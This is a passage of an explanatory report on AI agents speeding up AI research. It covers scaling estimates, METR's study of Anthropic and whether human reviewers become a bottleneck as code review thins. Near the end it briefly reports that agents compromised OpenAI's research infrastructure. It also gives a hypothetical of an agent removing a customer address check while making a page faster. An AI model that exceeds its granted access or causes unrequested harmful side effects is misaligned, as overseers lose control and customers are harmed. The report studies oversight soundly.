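| *λ* = 0.1 | 2.3 | 27 |
| *λ* = 0.4 | 3.5 | 2,600 |
| *λ* = 0.6 | 5 | 84,000 |

With good data from 100 agents, experimenters could distinguish the first row from the last but would struggle to tell the second from the third, and those two differ by a factor of three at a billion agents. The extrapolation also assumes that nothing new happens between a hundred agents and a billion. Average scores in Wang and colleagues' largest teams had already begun to fall, and a curve that has started to fall can't be used to predict results for a billion agents. Better tools could also change the curve's shape, as Naam acknowledges.

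More fundamentally, the two kinds of curve measure different things. In the growth models, *λ* determines how fast research goes, and Naam agrees that more agents make work faster. Scores on hard problems don't measure speed, and a percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100 even if the agents keep getting faster. If research consists of many steps that the agents can manage, speed is enough, because finishing those steps sooner brings later problems within reach. Naam's objection is strongest where progress needs an idea that none of the copies would have, because the growth models assume that enough effort will always produce the idea eventually.

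Experiments with communicating teams somewhat support the other side. On ARC-AGI-3, teams of five solved one game that no lone agent solved, a gain in ability and not just speed. OpenAI's success with the Navier–Stokes problem is weaker support, because nobody knows whether far fewer agents would have been enough.

Naam also cites OpenAI's research staff, who used 124 times as many tokens per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Those figures correspond to an exponent of about 0.1. This is not an estimate of *λ*, because chips limit how many experiments a company can run, and researchers may use extra tokens to design better experiments rather than more of them.

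The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubted that the question matters much while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

### Anthropic's faster year

Anthropic already uses AI heavily in its own research. In 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

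METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so this was not yet the fully automated research that the simulations describe.

The estimate measures how fast the models improved, not how many agents worked on them, so it can't determine *λ*. The same acceleration could have come from many agents with a low *λ*, fewer agents with a high *λ*, or better agents without any increase in their number.

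In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much extra research labour the acceleration would have required. Part of the growth in AI's capabilities comes from using more computing power, so doubling the overall rate of progress would require researchers to discover improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

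Cotra says this is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than giving each one a team of ten. To get ten times the effective effort by hiring equally good people, Anthropic would have needed about 22 times as many at a *λ* of 0.75, and 316 times as many at 0.4. Cotra thinks that probably no amount of hiring would have been enough, which would mean that human researchers have a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes.

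How much of the acceleration came from AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. This is separate from the computing used to train the models, which METR ruled out. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, while doubling both labour and computing for experiments doubles its speed. Counting the extra computing brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, a thousand times as many agents would be much less useful to a company that couldn't also expand its experiments.

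Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is evidence against a low limit on how many agents are useful, at least for now. Its strength is hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

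## Do the people who direct AI agents become the bottleneck?

The people who direct AI agents become the bottleneck if a person has to check every piece of work before anyone can use it. Agents can finish far more work than those people can approve, so running extra agents only lengthens the queue for approval. In the best-documented case so far, a company got around this limit by having people check less.

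### Five, fifty and five hundred agents

Suppose each piece of work takes *r* minutes of a person's time, including setting the task, answering the agent's questions and approving the result. If the person has *H* minutes a day for this:

Work completed per day = the smaller of (pieces the agents finish, *H* ÷ *r*)

Say each agent finishes four pieces a day, and the person has six hours a day and needs 12 minutes for each piece. She can approve 30 pieces a day, however many agents she runs:

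| Agents | Pieces finished per day | Review time needed | Pieces approved | Added to the queue each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 h | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 40 h | 30 | 170 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 400 h | 30 | 1,970 |

She runs out of time at seven or eight agents. If the agents worked twice as fast, only four would fill her time, and she would still approve 30 pieces a day. The same division gave the expert in Garicano's model a span of 32 workers.

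Extra agents can still be useful if a program can score their work. Fifty agents could make six or seven attempts at each of the 30 pieces, and she would see only the best attempt at each. Her output would still be 30 pieces, but they would be better.

### How many agents one person runs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents used by the company's research staff were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that much of this comes from machines working around the clock. One agent per person running nonstop would work three eight-hour days in every 24 hours, which is nearly all of the 3.1.

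According to Tunguz, an investor, the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. OpenAI's count uses each day's peak and includes agents that other agents started. Someone who gives a job to one agent, which then starts three helpers, therefore counts as running four but may answer questions from only one. People may also have been able to manage more agents than they chose to run.

Researchers differ greatly in how much they use agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. But spending is a rough guide to how many agents a person directs, because a more expensive model would raise the bill even if the number of agents stayed the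 same. Spending rose steeply in late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Agents still needed a lot of help with longer jobs. More than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at night may have to wait until morning for help. By November, agents were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to a later OpenAI post reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

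### The gap between tokens and experiments

If people were the bottleneck at OpenAI, researchers might use many more tokens without running many more experiments. Naam's figures, cited earlier, seem to fit this pattern, with 124 times as many tokens per person but only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam gives no dates for the comparison, and the text of OpenAI's post describes both trends but gives neither figure.

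The 124 depends heavily on the starting date and mostly reflects how little researchers used agents then. On the chart that Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending was near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Tunguz puts it at $14 in late March. Spending in late August was about four times the June level, about 43 times the March level and an almost arbitrarily large multiple of February's. The end date matters too, because use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

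The two figures may also describe different people. OpenAI counts experiments per "active experimenter", while its figures on agents cover the whole research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Suppose ten people run ten experiments each. If agents let them run sixteen each, and ten colleagues who had never run any start running four each, the total doubles from 100 to 200, but the average per active experimenter is still ten.

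Computing power further complicates the comparison because it limits how many experiments a company can run. OpenAI says its supply has grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. Agents also used many of their tokens for work that doesn't show up as extra experiments, such as writing code, monitoring training runs and giving technical help. One internal team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

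The gap is therefore weak evidence that people are the bottleneck. A record of how long each proposed experiment waited for a chip and how long it waited for a person would be better evidence. OpenAI does report that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, which fits its statement that people still decide what to work on.

### What happened to code review

Software companies keep better records of human checking, because a colleague usually reads each pull request before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

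Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company produced 3.1 times as many in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

This table turns the study's percentages into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
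|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. This looks like the cap in the model, with nearly all the extra work approved without comment or accepted with no human review.

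But three a month is too few to fill anyone's working hours. Reviewers may have preferred to work on their own code, or found less to say once software had caught the small errors. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the study the company also began letting software approve some changes, so part of the decline in human review was the company's decision.

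He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a security flaw that nobody has discovered yet, or code that will be hard to modify in two years. The study also can't show exactly how much of the extra output came from AI. It estimates that AI raised output per developer by a factor of 1.5 to 2.09, at a company where conditions were unusually favourable.

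*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) recounts similar findings from Faros AI, a vendor, whose data cover more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, and review time rose by 91 per cent. The average pull request was also 154 per cent larger, so these teams merged about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54) but completed only 21 per cent more tasks. Reviews may have taken longer because the changes were bigger, regardless of who wrote them. Teams that adopt AI eagerly may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

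### Ways to raise the cap

The simplest way to ease the bottleneck is to add reviewers, but they must understand the work well enough to judge it. The other methods reduce how much a person has to review.

Automatic checks work best when a program can test exactly what people want, as Lean does for proofs. But most work has requirements that nobody has written down. A test can confirm that an online shop charges the right amount, but it won't show that the payment page is confusing unless someone thought to test for that.

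With sampling, a person reviews a random selection of the work and lets the rest through. The person with 50 agents could check 30 of the 200 pieces they finish each day. If ten of the 200 were faulty, she would still have about one chance in five of seeing none of them. Over many days, sampling gives her a good estimate of how often agents make common mistakes, but it is a poor way to stop a rare, serious one, because any particular fault has an 85 per cent chance of getting past her.

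An AI reviewer could read everything and pass on only the doubtful pieces. If it passed on one in ten, her cap would rise from 30 pieces a day to 300, enough for 75 agents. But no person would see the faults it missed, and a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents is likely to share their blind spots. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up, which may be because the most overloaded developers were the most eager to try it. Developers also worried about relying on it too much.

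Replacing human reviewers has drawbacks even if the software finds every defect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge, trains newcomers and keeps a team aware of what its members are doing. A team that stops reading its own code will find it harder to judge what the agents propose next.

People can also delegate larger decisions. Suppose she approves ten related pieces together in 30 minutes instead of spending two hours on them separately. She can then get through 120 pieces a day, but she has less say in how the agents do each one. An agent told to make the payment page faster might remove the step where customers confirm their address. She would see that the page was faster, but she would learn about the missing step only when parcels went to the wrong addresses.

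Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes gradually giving agents more of this freedom. In one team, people at first reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed a person. The agents then learned to raise such decisions themselves. Anthropic engineers have let agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but the article, which promotes an Anthropic product, doesn't report how many were wrong.

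The article also recommends that agents save up their questions so that a person can answer them all at once. Some teams use an agent just to decide which messages reach people, which saves attention but brings back Simon's problem of what a filter leaves out. Others accept the limit on how much people can review, and restrict agents' daily work to match it.

### Is human direction worth the delay?

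The case for keeping people in charge is that agents can do serious damage and somebody has to decide what the work is for. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened safeguards. The company's chief scientist has since argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

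Human review may also slow a company down less than it appears to. If the company's chips can run only 30 experiments a day, a person who can approve 30 a day doesn't delay the work. When agents propose 2,000 experiments and only 30 can run, choosing good ones matters more than choosing quickly.

But a company that approves 200 pieces of work a day will outpace a competitor that approves 30, and customers may not be able to tell which one checked its work. If the faults appear years later or harm someone else, the faster company has little reason to slow down. Many employers already push their staff to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

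Their own case shows pressure from a target, which isn't quite the same as pressure from competitors. The company counted merged pull requests, and that number rose no matter how carefully anyone read them. Human review shrank, but there is no evidence that a rival forced the change. The rate at which changes were later undone also held steady, which suggests that some of the lost reviews had been catching very little. That is a fair argument for reviewing less.

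He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reader. A company can do this alone, but it will be at a disadvantage if its competitors don't follow. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that disadvantage. OpenAI supports one limited rule of this kind, which would require AI companies to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves itself. These reports could include how much of the agents' work people still check, though publishing the figure would not stop it from falling.
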